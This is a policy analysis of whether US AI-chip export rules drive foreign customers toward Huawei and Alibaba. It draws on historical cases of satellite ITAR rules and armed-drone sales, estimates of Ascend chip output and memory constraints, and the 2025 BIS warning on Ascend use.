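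A government may also sign with Huawei because it is annoyed about US tariffs, but cite export controls as the reason. Comparing it with a similar country where US terms had not tightened would help show whether the controls led to the contract.

### How much computing would move?

The immediate effect of a restriction depends on three quantities:

compute moved = the smaller of (unmet demand × diversion ratio) and Chinese supply

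Unmet demand is the computing that customers would have bought from American suppliers without the terms. The diversion ratio is the share of that demand that shifts to Chinese suppliers. Chinese supply is the computing those suppliers could deliver to the country in the same period. Amounts below are in H100 equivalents.

Suppose BIS had enforced the Diffusion Rule, and buyers in one tier-two country had tried to order 80,000 H100 equivalents in 2025. The national cap of 50,000 would have left up to 30,000 of demand unmet. The true figure could be much lower, because a cap encourages companies to ask for more than they would otherwise want, as the Semiconductor Industry Association predicted. If buyers had inflated their orders by 20,000, unmet demand would have been 10,000. If the country's government had persuaded Washington to double the cap, there would have been no unmet demand.

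Nobody has measured the diversion ratio, so the values here are guesses. The ratio might be 10% if most disappointed buyers rented from American cloud companies, or 60% if most insisted on owning their hardware and distrusted the US government.

By Anthropic's figures, an Ascend 910C performs 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of 12,480, so five of them match about four H100s, and Kessler's maximum of 200,000 chips would match about 160,000 H100s. Chinese supply to this country would be equivalent to 1,600 H100s if it received 1% of those chips, or 16,000 if it received 10%. The 10% share is generous, given that "most or all" of the chips were to stay in China.

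| Assumptions | Demand turning to Chinese suppliers | Chinese supply | Compute moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three low | 10,000 × 10% = 1,000 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| High demand, low diversion, high supply | 30,000 × 10% = 3,000 | 16,000 | 3,000 |
| High demand, high diversion, low supply | 30,000 × 60% = 18,000 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| All three high | 30,000 × 60% = 18,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |

The results range from about 1% to 20% of the original 80,000. When Chinese supply is low, customers' resentment hardly matters, because Huawei could not have served most of those who wanted to switch. It matters more as production grows. The lowest estimate the Hudson Institute quotes for Huawei's 2026 output is 62,000 B300 equivalents, or about 235,000 H100s by TPP. A tenth of that would cover all 18,000, and the outcome would then depend on customers' preferences.

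This calculation covers only Chinese chips. A Chinese cloud company that already had Nvidia chips in the region could use them to meet some of the demand, which would raise Chinese supply.

We also can't infer from the unmet demand how much Nvidia would lose. If Nvidia can sell every chip its manufacturers can make, a chip that a capped country can't buy will go to another customer. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), recommended pairing restrictions with more active promotion of American computing abroad. By 2026, CNAS was describing chip production as a binding constraint on the expansion of AI computing, which would limit what promotion could achieve for now.

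### Lost orders now, or a stronger Huawei later

Losing sales of 1,000 chips would hardly affect Nvidia. But the critics were at least as worried that foreign customers might help Huawei grow over several years. Glueck predicted a surge of capital and demand that would "relieve the PRC from needing to directly subsidize Chinese manufacturers".

The long-run version of the argument is that foreign sales help Chinese suppliers improve both their chips and their software. Foreign orders give Chinese manufacturers revenue to invest and practice in making chips with fewer defects. Engineers in the customers' countries learn CANN, Huawei's programming software, adapt models to it and fix its bugs, which makes it easier for the next customer to switch. Brookings described a similar cycle for American companies, in which strong global sales pay for investment in the next generation of chips. According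 to the Wilson Center, each sale that an American company forfeits to a Chinese one reduces the American company's research budget and adds to the Chinese company's.

The long-run version of the argument can be right even if few orders move at first. Orders lost this year depend on what Huawei can deliver this year, but a customer can start preparing to switch long before the chips are available. It might train a few engineers or try out a small cluster. The rule's withdrawal would not necessarily stop this, because customers had already learned that Washington was willing to ration chips. Harithas considered this kind of slow drift a greater danger than an immediate move to Huawei. He thought the rule would hold only while compliance cost less than switching, other AI stacks remained too inefficient, and China's stack developed more slowly than Washington expected.

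But it is not clear how much Huawei needs foreign customers. As long as it can sell every chip it makes in China, an order from Malaysia displaces a Chinese order and adds little revenue or manufacturing experience. The Chinese chip industry is not obviously short of money either. Anthropic cites a forecast that China would invest $76 billion in its chip supply chain in 2025 and 2026. And Chinese developers, who cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips, have good reason to improve Huawei's CANN software whether or not Malaysian customers use it. US restrictions on China itself may therefore contribute far more to Huawei's learning than the terms offered to other countries do. Foreign demand will matter more when Huawei can make more chips than it can sell in China.

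Proponents can defend the long-run version indefinitely by asking for more time. It would count against that version if Huawei still exported almost no Ascend chips several years after it had chips to spare, or if the CANN developer community remained almost entirely Chinese despite growing sales abroad. Growing exports would not prove the argument right, because low prices could also cause them.

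The rules in force since November 2026 allow a better comparison, because operators in Malaysia need a licence for advanced Nvidia chips and those in Kenya generally do not. If Huawei's market share grows as much in Kenya as in Malaysia, after allowing for differences in income and existing suppliers, US terms are probably not the reason.

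## Earlier cases: satellites and armed drones

Before anyone restricted AI chips, American companies warned that export rules would send buyers elsewhere for commercial satellites in the 2000s and armed drones in the 2010s. In both cases foreign rivals gained business while US terms were strict, though the evidence that the terms were responsible is stronger for drones.

### How satellites became munitions

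In 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket failed while carrying an American-made satellite, Intelsat 708. Engineers from two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, reviewed China's investigation without an export licence, and the US Defense Department concluded that the engineers had very likely led China to the true cause. Congress was alarmed because rockets and ballistic missiles have a lot in common. Effective March 1999, it moved commercial communications satellites from Commerce Department licensing to the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern weapons.

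Commerce had presumed that it would approve satellite exports, according to Burris's *Tilting at windmills* (2010). Under ITAR, a manufacturer needed the State Department's approval before it could bid or discuss technical details with a foreign customer. The average wait for that approval doubled from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), which drew on a government survey of 202 space companies. Experts cited in Via Satellite's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) said that some foreign governments set deadlines that no company waiting for ITAR approval could meet. Such deadlines may have suited governments that already wanted to buy from European companies.

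The State Department refused only about 1% of applications, so most customers faced delay rather than refusal. China was the exception, because US policy barred exports of American space technology to China. The ban also affected customers in other countries, who could not launch satellites with American parts on China's Long March rockets.

In 2002, the French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, supposedly without American parts. The company's share of the commercial market rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004. The Space Review noted that after the rules changed, Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to US controls and chose European ones.

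### How much of the fall did the rules cause?

The Air Force Research Laboratory measured the American share of the world market in several ways:

| Measure of US share | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
| Those in geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

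Geostationary satellites, which each stay above one point on the equator, are large and expensive, and manufacturers compete hard for the orders. The other satellites in the middle row include the Iridium and Globalstar networks, which flew in low orbits. American companies built most of them in the late 1990s, which made the starting share unusually high. The geostationary figures are therefore probably the best guide to competitiveness. They show a fall of 10 percentage points, about half the fall in revenue share.

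Estimates of lost sales vary widely. In the Air Force survey, companies reported that ITAR licensing had cost them $2.35 billion in sales between 2003 and 2006, or $588 million a year, mainly because of slow processing. That was about 18% of the sales they made under ITAR. They put their losses from Commerce Department licensing at less than $1 million, or 0.3% of the much smaller sales they made under it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) found losses between $988 million and $2 billion for 2009 to 2012, at most $500 million a year. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, estimated losses of $20.8 billion for 1999 to 2009, or about $1.9 billion a year, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S. Lost Thousands of Jobs, Billions of Dollars Because of Export Law*.

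World revenue from satellite manufacturing averaged about $10.2 billion a year from 2002 to 2006. If American companies had kept their 63% share, they would have earned about $2.2 billion a year more than they did. The trade group's estimate is close to that amount, so it is plausible only if the rules caused nearly all of the fall in share. The Air Force survey's figure is about a quarter of that amount. The survey covered components and services as well as satellites, and the companies answering it had an interest in looser rules. But it left out contracts that companies never bid for.

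John Hoffner argues in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (2020) that even the more modest claims are too strong. He points out that the industry records revenue when a satellite is launched, usually at least three years after the customer orders it. More than half of the fall in revenue share (11 of 21 points) came in 1999–2001, when most satellites being launched had probably been ordered before the rules changed. Hoffner also blames the dot-com crash, which bankrupted Iridium and Globalstar. He notes that the American share was recovering by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while satellites were still under ITAR. In 2011, William Reinsch, a prominent trade lobbyist, had described the lost business as "market share that is permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry*.

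The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the American figures include satellites for the US government, which would not have bought from Alcatel anyway. The government provided 74% of American manufacturers' revenue in 2016, according to the Satellite Industry Association's *State of the Satellite Industry Report* (2017). A few expensive spy satellites could have raised the American share in 2013 even if no foreign customers had returned.

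Still, Hoffner's point about timing is hard to rebut, and it also applies to ITAR-free satellites, since the first one launched only in April 2005. European governments were also investing directly in their satellite makers. The rules probably reduced American companies' sales, most clearly to Chinese operators and to customers who wanted a Chinese launch, but they are unlikely to explain most of the fall.

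### The end of the ITAR-free satellite, and the 2014 reform

Thales Alenia Space, which took over Alcatel's satellite business, launched about half a dozen satellites and payloads on Long March rockets, SpaceNews reported. But the State Department had been investigating their parts since 2008, and some American suppliers had shipped components without the right licence. By 2013 Thales could no longer send its design to China. It moved Turkmenistan's first communications satellite to SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, so an American company won the launch.

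China's rocket industry did not need foreign business to improve. De Selding judges in *Globalizing small-satellite supply chain makes US ITAR regulations less relevant* that the American ban stunted China's launch exports but failed completely to slow its rocket development, because demand at home was so strong. Huawei may also be able to improve without foreign business.

Most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department licensing on 10 November 2014, but foreign orders did not surge. American manufacturers won 15 commercial geostationary orders in 2013, 12 in 2014, 11 in 2015, 10 in 2016 and 4 in 2017, according to the Satellite Industry Association's *State of the Satellite Industry Report* (2021). Orders were falling worldwide, so this does not show that the reform was useless. The ban on China also stayed in place, so the customers who had most wanted an ITAR-free satellite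 gained nothing.

More recent figures are weak evidence about the effect of export rules. American companies built 83% of the commercially procured satellites launched in 2025 but earned only 47% of the manufacturing revenue, according to the Satellite Industry Association's *Affordability and Productivity Drive Historic Satellite Industry Growth* (2026). The count includes the many Starlink satellites that SpaceX makes for its own internet service.

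### Armed drones

Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement from 1987, members apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, including the American MQ-9 Reaper. China never joined. For years Britain was the only foreign buyer of American armed drones.

The United Arab Emirates asked for armed American drones in the early 2010s, and the United States offered an unarmed version of the Predator. The UAE bought Wing Loong drones from China. Jordan could not get even the unarmed Predator and bought the CH-4B, from a different Chinese manufacturer. Saudi Arabia bought both Chinese types. Iraq, Egypt and Nigeria also acquired Chinese armed drones, but it is less clear whether they would have bought American ones. Wing Loongs reportedly sold for a few million dollars at most, a small fraction of the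 price of a Reaper, and China attached fewer conditions to their use, so some of these buyers might have chosen Chinese drones even if they could have bought armed American ones.

The Emirates asked for American drones first, turned to China after a refusal, and asked for Reapers again when Washington became more willing to sell. Price does not seem to have been decisive, at least in this case. There is no comparable record of a customer leaving an American cloud because of the AI Diffusion Rule.

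Some buyers regretted their choice. Jordan put its CH-4Bs up for sale in 2019, only a few years after buying them. The same year, American military officials reported that maintenance problems had left just one of Iraq's more than ten CH-4s fully fit for use. The UAE, by contrast, used its Wing Loongs heavily in Libya.

Washington loosened its drone export policy in stages. In 2015 it allowed sales of armed drones under strict conditions, and in 2018 it let manufacturers sell some of them directly to foreign governments. In 2020 it stopped applying the presumption of denial to drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour, including the Reaper. It also approved a sale of up to 18 Reapers to the Emirates that year for almost $3 billion, but the deal stalled. In 2025 the State Department said it would treat large drones more like crewed aircraft than like missiles.

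By then Chinese companies also faced a Turkish competitor. The Emirates had bought its Bayraktar TB2s, and Saudi Arabia had ordered its larger Akinci. In the early 2010s, a Gulf state that Washington refused had few alternatives to China, since Israel, the other big exporter, had no diplomatic relations with the Gulf monarchies. The diversion ratio to China was probably high at first and lower once Turkey had a drone to sell.

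### When buyers switched, and whether cloud customers are in the same position

Customers left because they could not get the American product or could not get it in time. Compliance cost the American space industry about $49 million a year, a twelfth of the sales it said it was losing to ITAR. Paperwork was a greater deterrent to small suppliers. The smallest spent almost 8% of their foreign sales on compliance, compared with about 1% for the largest contractors, and some stopped exporting. One told the Bureau of Industry and Security that the complexity of the rules exceeded "the potential value of the opportunities". This left foreign customers with fewer American companies to choose from, even if they had no paperwork of their own.

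A ministry that rents computing from Microsoft has little in common with a satellite operator in 2006, because it is not waiting for a licence. A Malaysian company that wants to buy accelerators is in a much more similar position. It now needs a licence, and if the wait is long it could lose contracts, as American satellite makers did under ITAR. The November 2026 rule is too new to show how long the wait will be.

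In both earlier cases, rivals could also supply the product. European companies already made satellites of the same class, and Chinese factories could deliver drones within a reasonable time. Huawei had few AI chips to spare in 2025, so that year is a poor match for either case, though its new overseas service may make later years more comparable.

Customers who give up on an American product may turn to suppliers outside China. Satellite buyers went mainly to Europe, and some drone buyers later went to Turkey. Buyers who cannot get American AI chips have fewer alternatives, because no European or Turkish company sells AI accelerators on a scale close to Nvidia's. But a cloud customer can rent American chips from an American company that is allowed to install them nearby, an option Jordan did not have.

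Buyers in both cases could switch suppliers without replacing much of what they already owned. A satellite operator can order its next satellite from a different manufacturer and keep the rest of its fleet, and Jordan had no armed American drones to replace. Switching is much harder for a bank with ten years of records and software on Amazon's cloud. A ministry commissioning its first chatbot is more like Jordan, because it has little to move.

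Renting also makes a mistake easier to undo. Large communications satellites now often last more than 15 years, so a manufacturer that loses an order may wait that long for another chance. Iraq was left with drones it could not keep flying. Huawei maintains the Ascend chips that customers rent from Huawei Cloud, and a customer unhappy with the service can leave when its contract ends. A company that buys Ascend chips for its own data centre takes on more of the risk Iraq faced, because it will need Huawei's engineers and spare parts for years.

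## Whether Huawei can supply enough AI chips abroad

In 2025, Huawei had little to offer customers abroad who gave up on Nvidia. Bloomberg reported in July that Huawei had approached potential buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, offering to sell low thousands of its older Ascend 910B chips. The better 910C was too scarce to export, so Huawei offered remote access to 910C machines in China instead. It had not completed a sale when Bloomberg published its report.

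### Announcements and working machines

In June 2026, the head of Huawei's Latin American cloud business declined to give Patrick a timeline for bringing the Ascend 950 chip to the region, and said it was "still in the early stages" of deployment even in China. By September, Huawei was exploring Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). In November, TransMedia's *Brasil, Chile, México y Colombia los cuatro países para nuevas inversiones* (2026) listed Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Colombia as the countries where Huawei intended to invest in data centres with the 950DT, the version with faster memory. These are plans, and no chips are known to have arrived.

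The clearest case of Ascend chips already working for foreign customers is in China itself. A cluster of Ascend 950DT chips began operating in the port of Shantou in mid-November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). It stands beside a landing station for China Telecom's undersea cables. Foreign users send requests to Shantou, where the chips process them and send back the answers. The Chinese companies behind the project call this exporting tokens, after the small units of text that a language model reads and writes.

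The cluster cost 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT card in September, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). At that price, the budget would buy fewer than 4,000 cards, which match about 2,000 of Nvidia's H100s. The arrangement would suit a software company that needs cheap product descriptions, but not a ministry that has to keep pension records in its own country.

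Huawei Cloud's Ascend 950 service, which opened to overseas customers on 30 November, may work the same way. TechNode reported the opening without naming a customer or a data centre. Huawei said in its product announcement that the service can sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a fault within 10 minutes.

IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026) reports that demand is strongest in Southeast Asia and the Emirates, relaying The Register's account of an interview with Huawei's chairman, Xu Zhijun. Xu said customers wanted to diversify their suppliers. A seller's description of demand is weak evidence until customers sign contracts. But if Xu is right about their motive, it fits Brad Smith's warning about uncertainty much better than the complaints about paperwork.

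### How many Ascend chips Huawei makes

Jeffrey Kessler's estimate of at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 now looks far too low, at least as a count of what Huawei could ship. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 for that year, up from 507,000 in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. The research group Epoch AI puts 2025 production at 800,000.

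Kessler may have counted only the chips that Chinese factories could make from scratch. Huawei had evaded export controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million dies (the silicon pieces that do the computing) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and it used them in its 2024 and 2025 chips. Some published figures also count dies rather than finished chips, and each 910C contains two dies. Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across all models, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*.

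Huawei's own figures also imply a larger number. It said in September 2026 that more than 1,000 of its 910C "supernodes" were in use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has the full 384 chips, they hold at least 384,000 910C chips, though Huawei made some of those chips in 2026.

Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips for 2026, the same number Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. The last column below uses Epoch's method to convert chips into H100 equivalents.

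| Chip | Units in 2026 | Where the memory comes from | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Three quarters Chinese, the rest smuggled | 160,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

Epoch expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. That puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch's ranges. Epoch's total for Huawei is nearly four times the lowest estimate that the Hudson Institute quotes for 2026, so outside estimates of Huawei's output are quite uncertain.

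In the earlier example, customers in a country that had reached its cap turned to Chinese suppliers for the equivalent of up to 18,000 H100s. About 2% of Huawei's 2026 output would cover that. But if Huawei exported 5% of that output, all its foreign customers together would get the equivalent of 44,000 H100s, less than the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a single tier-two country over three years. Huawei can therefore probably supply a few showcase projects, but it cannot replace Nvidia across the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Africa.

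### Chinese buyers

Even 2% is a lot for Huawei to spare when customers in China want more chips than it can make. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, The Straits Times reported. That is half of Epoch's estimate of the chip's 2026 production. Alibaba and ByteDance are buying the 950PR. Huawei has admitted that it cannot keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

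Prices suggest the same. The Straits Times put a recent increase for the 950DT at 60%, while China Economic Review, relaying Reuters, gave a range of 20% to 50% over two months, depending on the contract. A company trying to win foreign markets with cheap hardware, as Huawei did in telecoms, would not normally be raising prices this quickly. (It could still charge foreign customers less.)

The 2026 remote-access rule probably makes the shortage worse for foreign buyers. Chinese companies that were renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia may now have to do more of their computing on Chinese chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects the restriction to hurt China's AI industry in the short term and to speed up the development of domestic alternatives, according to ServerNews. In the meantime, these companies are competing with foreign customers for Huawei's chips. The rule gives Malaysian operators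 a reason to try Huawei's Ascend chips, but it may also leave fewer for them to buy.

Beijing could override this. The Straits Times describes Huawei as leading a government-backed campaign to export Chinese AI technology. The government may well decide that a few thousand chips are worth more in a friendly foreign capital than in Inner Mongolia, though exporting them would leave fewer for China's own AI companies.

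### Memory and machine tools

US export controls restrict sales to China of advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. As a result, SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does with its leading process. Epoch AI expects that gap to last until at least 2030.

SMIC can still make a large number of these less advanced dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of the year. It estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month, of which Ascend would need at most 20,000. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* is less optimistic, noting that SMIC gets far fewer working dies per wafer than TSMC and citing a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished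 chip. A comparable chip takes about three months at TSMC.

The tighter limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory dies placed next to the processor. A chip running a language model repeatedly reads the model's parameters from memory, so a fast processor with slow memory is idle much of the time. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate HBM production, and US controls bar them from selling it to China.

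Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the controls took effect, but Epoch expects Huawei's share to run out in 2026. CXMT, the main Chinese producer, is only starting to make HBM in volume. This limited supply is probably why Huawei designed the 950PR around slower memory, which makes the chip better suited to processing prompts than to generating answers.

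Epoch estimates that Huawei would make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, barely more than it makes now with HBM from all sources. Smuggling HBM or using slower memory would raise that figure. For 2030, Epoch's optimistic case is 12 to 18 million, enough to supply Chinese buyers and still export on a large scale. The argument that customers will switch to Chinese suppliers in the long run is therefore more plausible for 2030 than for the next two years. It also depends on how fast China's memory makers progress, and the terms Washington offers Malaysia or Kenya have little effect on that.

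### An Ascend 950 against an Nvidia chip

The figures below compare the better version of the Ascend 950 with Nvidia's H100 and with the B300, its main chip of the past year. Most come from Epoch AI and the rest from Nvidia's specifications.

| | Ascend 950DT | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,000 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 4,500 trillion |
| 4-bit operations per second | 2,000 trillion | Not supported | 13,500 trillion |
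| Memory | Up to 144 GB | 80 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB per second | 3.35 TB per second | 8 TB per second |

The 950DT has half the computing power of a four-year-old Nvidia chip, though its memory is slightly faster. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 8,000, lower than the 12,480 of Huawei's own 910C. Huawei shrank the dies, probably because SMIC can make smaller ones with fewer defects.

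Suppose a Malaysian operator is refused three GB300 racks, which hold 216 Nvidia chips. It would need about 1,600 of Huawei's Ascend 950s to get the same total processing performance (TPP). Those would cost about $60 million at the September price of just over $37,000 each. The Nvidia chips would cost about $9 million at Epoch's price of $40,000 each. If the operator mainly runs finished models, memory bandwidth may be the fairer measure. It would then need 432 Ascends, which would cost about $16 million, still nearly twice as much as the Nvidia chips. Epoch found a smaller gap because it assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT. These figures exclude the work of moving software to Huawei's chips.

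Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of its 910C chips and performs about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 180,000 trillion for Nvidia's GB200 rack of 72 chips. It also has 49 terabytes of memory, compared with 14 for Nvidia's rack. But SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that the CloudMatrix draws 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's rack, so each operation takes 2.3 times as much electricity. An operator in Abu Dhabi might accept that, but one in Nairobi, where power is more expensive and less reliable, would find it harder.

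The newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. At full size, it has about the same TPP as 15 GB300 racks and nearly four times their memory. But every chip in an Nvidia rack can communicate with every other at full speed, while messages between distant chips in a SuperPoD have to share links that may be congested. Epoch points out that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how much this matters.

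The limits of Huawei's chips would matter most for training large models. DeepSeek tried to train one on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed even with the company's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. A few dozen Ascend 950DT chips would probably be good enough for a ministry's pensions chatbot.

### The May 2025 warning

A foreign buyer also has to consider whether using an Ascend chip is legal. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published guidance on General Prohibition 10. This provision forbids anyone to buy, finance, store or use an item covered by US export rules if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it (Arnold & Porter, *Rescind and Replace*, 2025). BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably used American technology or tools to make its Ascend chips without the necessary licence. Anyone who used the chips could therefore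 be breaking the rules too, even with no other connection to the United States.

BIS first said in a press release that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. The Decoder's *U.S. is cracking down on Huawei's AI hardware* reported more cautiously that using them could break the rules. BIS soon revised the press release to only alert companies to the risks of using Chinese AI chips. BIS's formal *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) is close to the revised version, warning that using the chips "risks violating U.S. export controls" and may lead to enforcement action.

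The milder wording did little to reassure lawyers. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) treats the guidance as a prohibition in practice. The firm thinks a buyer would find it difficult to show that a particular chip was made legally. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) concludes that any use effectively requires a licence. Lichtenbaum's *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) reads the guidance as putting companies in the United States and abroad on notice, which would make it harder for them to plead ignorance later.

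The guidance names the 910B, 910C and 910D as examples, but it also covers other Chinese chips that meet the technical parameters for control. One of these parameters is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, which the Ascend 950 comfortably exceeds. A company that owns 950s is clearly using them, but it is more debatable whether a bank that rents an hour on Huawei Cloud is using them in the same sense.

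The threat is most serious for companies that still want American technology. A Gulf data-centre company waiting for a licence to import Nvidia chips would be reckless to install Huawei's Ascend chips, because BIS could refuse the licence or put the company on the Entity List. Crowell & Moring note that BIS can list a company even if it has broken no US law. Lenders may also hesitate, since the prohibition covers financing. But a company that BIS has already refused a licence has much less to lose. Strict terms therefore weaken the deterrent for the customers they affect most, which supports the critics' argument.

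China's commerce ministry warned later in May 2025 that anyone who helped enforce the US measures might be violating Chinese law. A company that does business in both countries could therefore get into trouble with the US for using Ascend chips, or with China for publicly refusing to use them.

The guidance also makes Huawei's poor export record harder to interpret. Huawei made its 2025 offers in the Gulf and Thailand after the guidance was issued, so the lack of sales may reflect legal caution as well as the small number and modest quality of the chips.

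### Chinese clouds that run on Nvidia chips

Alibaba Cloud's international service has long rented out machines with Nvidia accelerators. In August 2026, Alibaba put on sale a large system built from chips it designed itself, but only for users in China, according to TechRadar's *Rent a supernode by the hour*.

Alibaba does not appear to publish how many accelerators it has abroad or who made them, so outsiders cannot tell what share of its overseas AI capacity depends on American chips. The share is probably large, because Alibaba does not sell its own system abroad and Huawei has exported hardly any Ascend chips.

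US rules therefore limit what Alibaba can offer a customer in Jakarta. Exporters need a licence to send Alibaba advanced chips, even for its data centres outside China. Alibaba can keep using the chips it already has or rent newer ones from a local operator. Since November 2026, however, the operator has also needed a licence for large rentals, and the rule appears to have no exception for computing that Alibaba would resell to local customers.

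A Malaysian bank that left Microsoft to escape US export rules could therefore end up using older Nvidia chips, from a supplier that has more trouble than Microsoft getting new ones. Alibaba could eventually equip its foreign data centres with its own chips or Huawei's, but for now it is competing with other Chinese companies for the Ascend 950.

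## How far Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud have expanded, and why

Alibaba and Huawei have few advanced AI chips to spare for foreign customers, but both sell ordinary cloud computing in many countries. If strict US terms drive customers to them, their growth should have sped up when the terms tightened, especially in the countries the terms affected.

### Alibaba's overseas cloud regions

Alibaba opened its Hong Kong data centre in 2014. A year later, according to Alibaba Group's *Aliyun to Open Singapore Cloud Data Center* (2015), it announced one in Singapore, which also became its headquarters for overseas business. Fortune (2016) reported plans for four more, in Dubai, Germany, Japan and Australia, to win business from Amazon and Microsoft. Digital News Asia's *Alibaba Cloud doubles down on ASEAN region* describes Alibaba as the first global cloud company with data centres in both Malaysia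 and Indonesia.

| Years | Where Alibaba opened its first cloud region |
|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | Hong Kong, Singapore, United States |
| 2016–2018 | United Arab Emirates, Germany, Japan, Australia, Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Britain |
| 2019–2024 | The Philippines and South Korea, among others |
| 2025 | Mexico |
| 2026, to October | France, Netherlands |

Alibaba has since closed its Indian and Australian regions. It has also expanded in countries where it already operated, opening data centres in Malaysia and the Philippines in mid-2025, a second one in Dubai in October 2025, and a second Malaysian region, in Johor, in June 2026. The Johor region brought its total in Malaysia to five data centres, its largest presence in Southeast Asia, according to Alibaba Cloud (2026).

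Cloud companies also count availability zones, each of which is roughly one to three large data centres with their own power and cooling. Alibaba had 49 zones in 18 regions in about 2018, according to DCD, and 91 zones in 29 regions by September 2025. Its Amsterdam opening on 29 October 2026 brought the total to 109 zones in 32 regions, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Cloud Launches First Public Cloud Region in the Netherlands* (2026). These totals include China, which had 14 of the 29 regions in 2025, according to Briefly's *Alibaba Cloud plans expansion into Europe, South America*. That left about 15 regions abroad, and there are probably about 18 now. Alibaba's totals are not entirely consistent, since it reported 32 regions in June 2026 but 31 in September.

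Alibaba announced its current plan on 23 September 2026. Over the following 12 months, it would open its first regions in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands and expand in Malaysia, Germany, the United Arab Emirates, France and Hong Kong, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Cloud Expands Global Infrastructure and AI Portfolio* (2026). Alibaba Cloud (2025) had already promised data centres in the Netherlands, France and Brazil a year earlier. Brazil was not on the 2026 list, and Alibaba does not appear to have announced an opening there.

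The company also set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032, according to *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. That is almost six times the capacity projected for all of Malaysia in 2027, though much of the company's capacity will presumably be in China.

Most of the evidence about timing comes from Alibaba because few of Huawei Cloud's opening dates are easy to find.

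### Revenue and market share

Neither company appears to publish its cloud revenue from outside China. Public estimates of market share in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Africa are also scarce, so it is hard to say with confidence how Alibaba and Huawei compare there with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Worldwide market share is a weak test of whether customers are moving to Alibaba. Alibaba's share has stayed at about 4%, so its sales have roughly kept pace with a fast-growing market, but even a large shift among foreign customers might not change that figure. If a tenth of Alibaba's cloud revenue came from abroad and its foreign sales doubled relative to the market, its share would rise from 4% to 4.4%, which most reports would still show as 4%.

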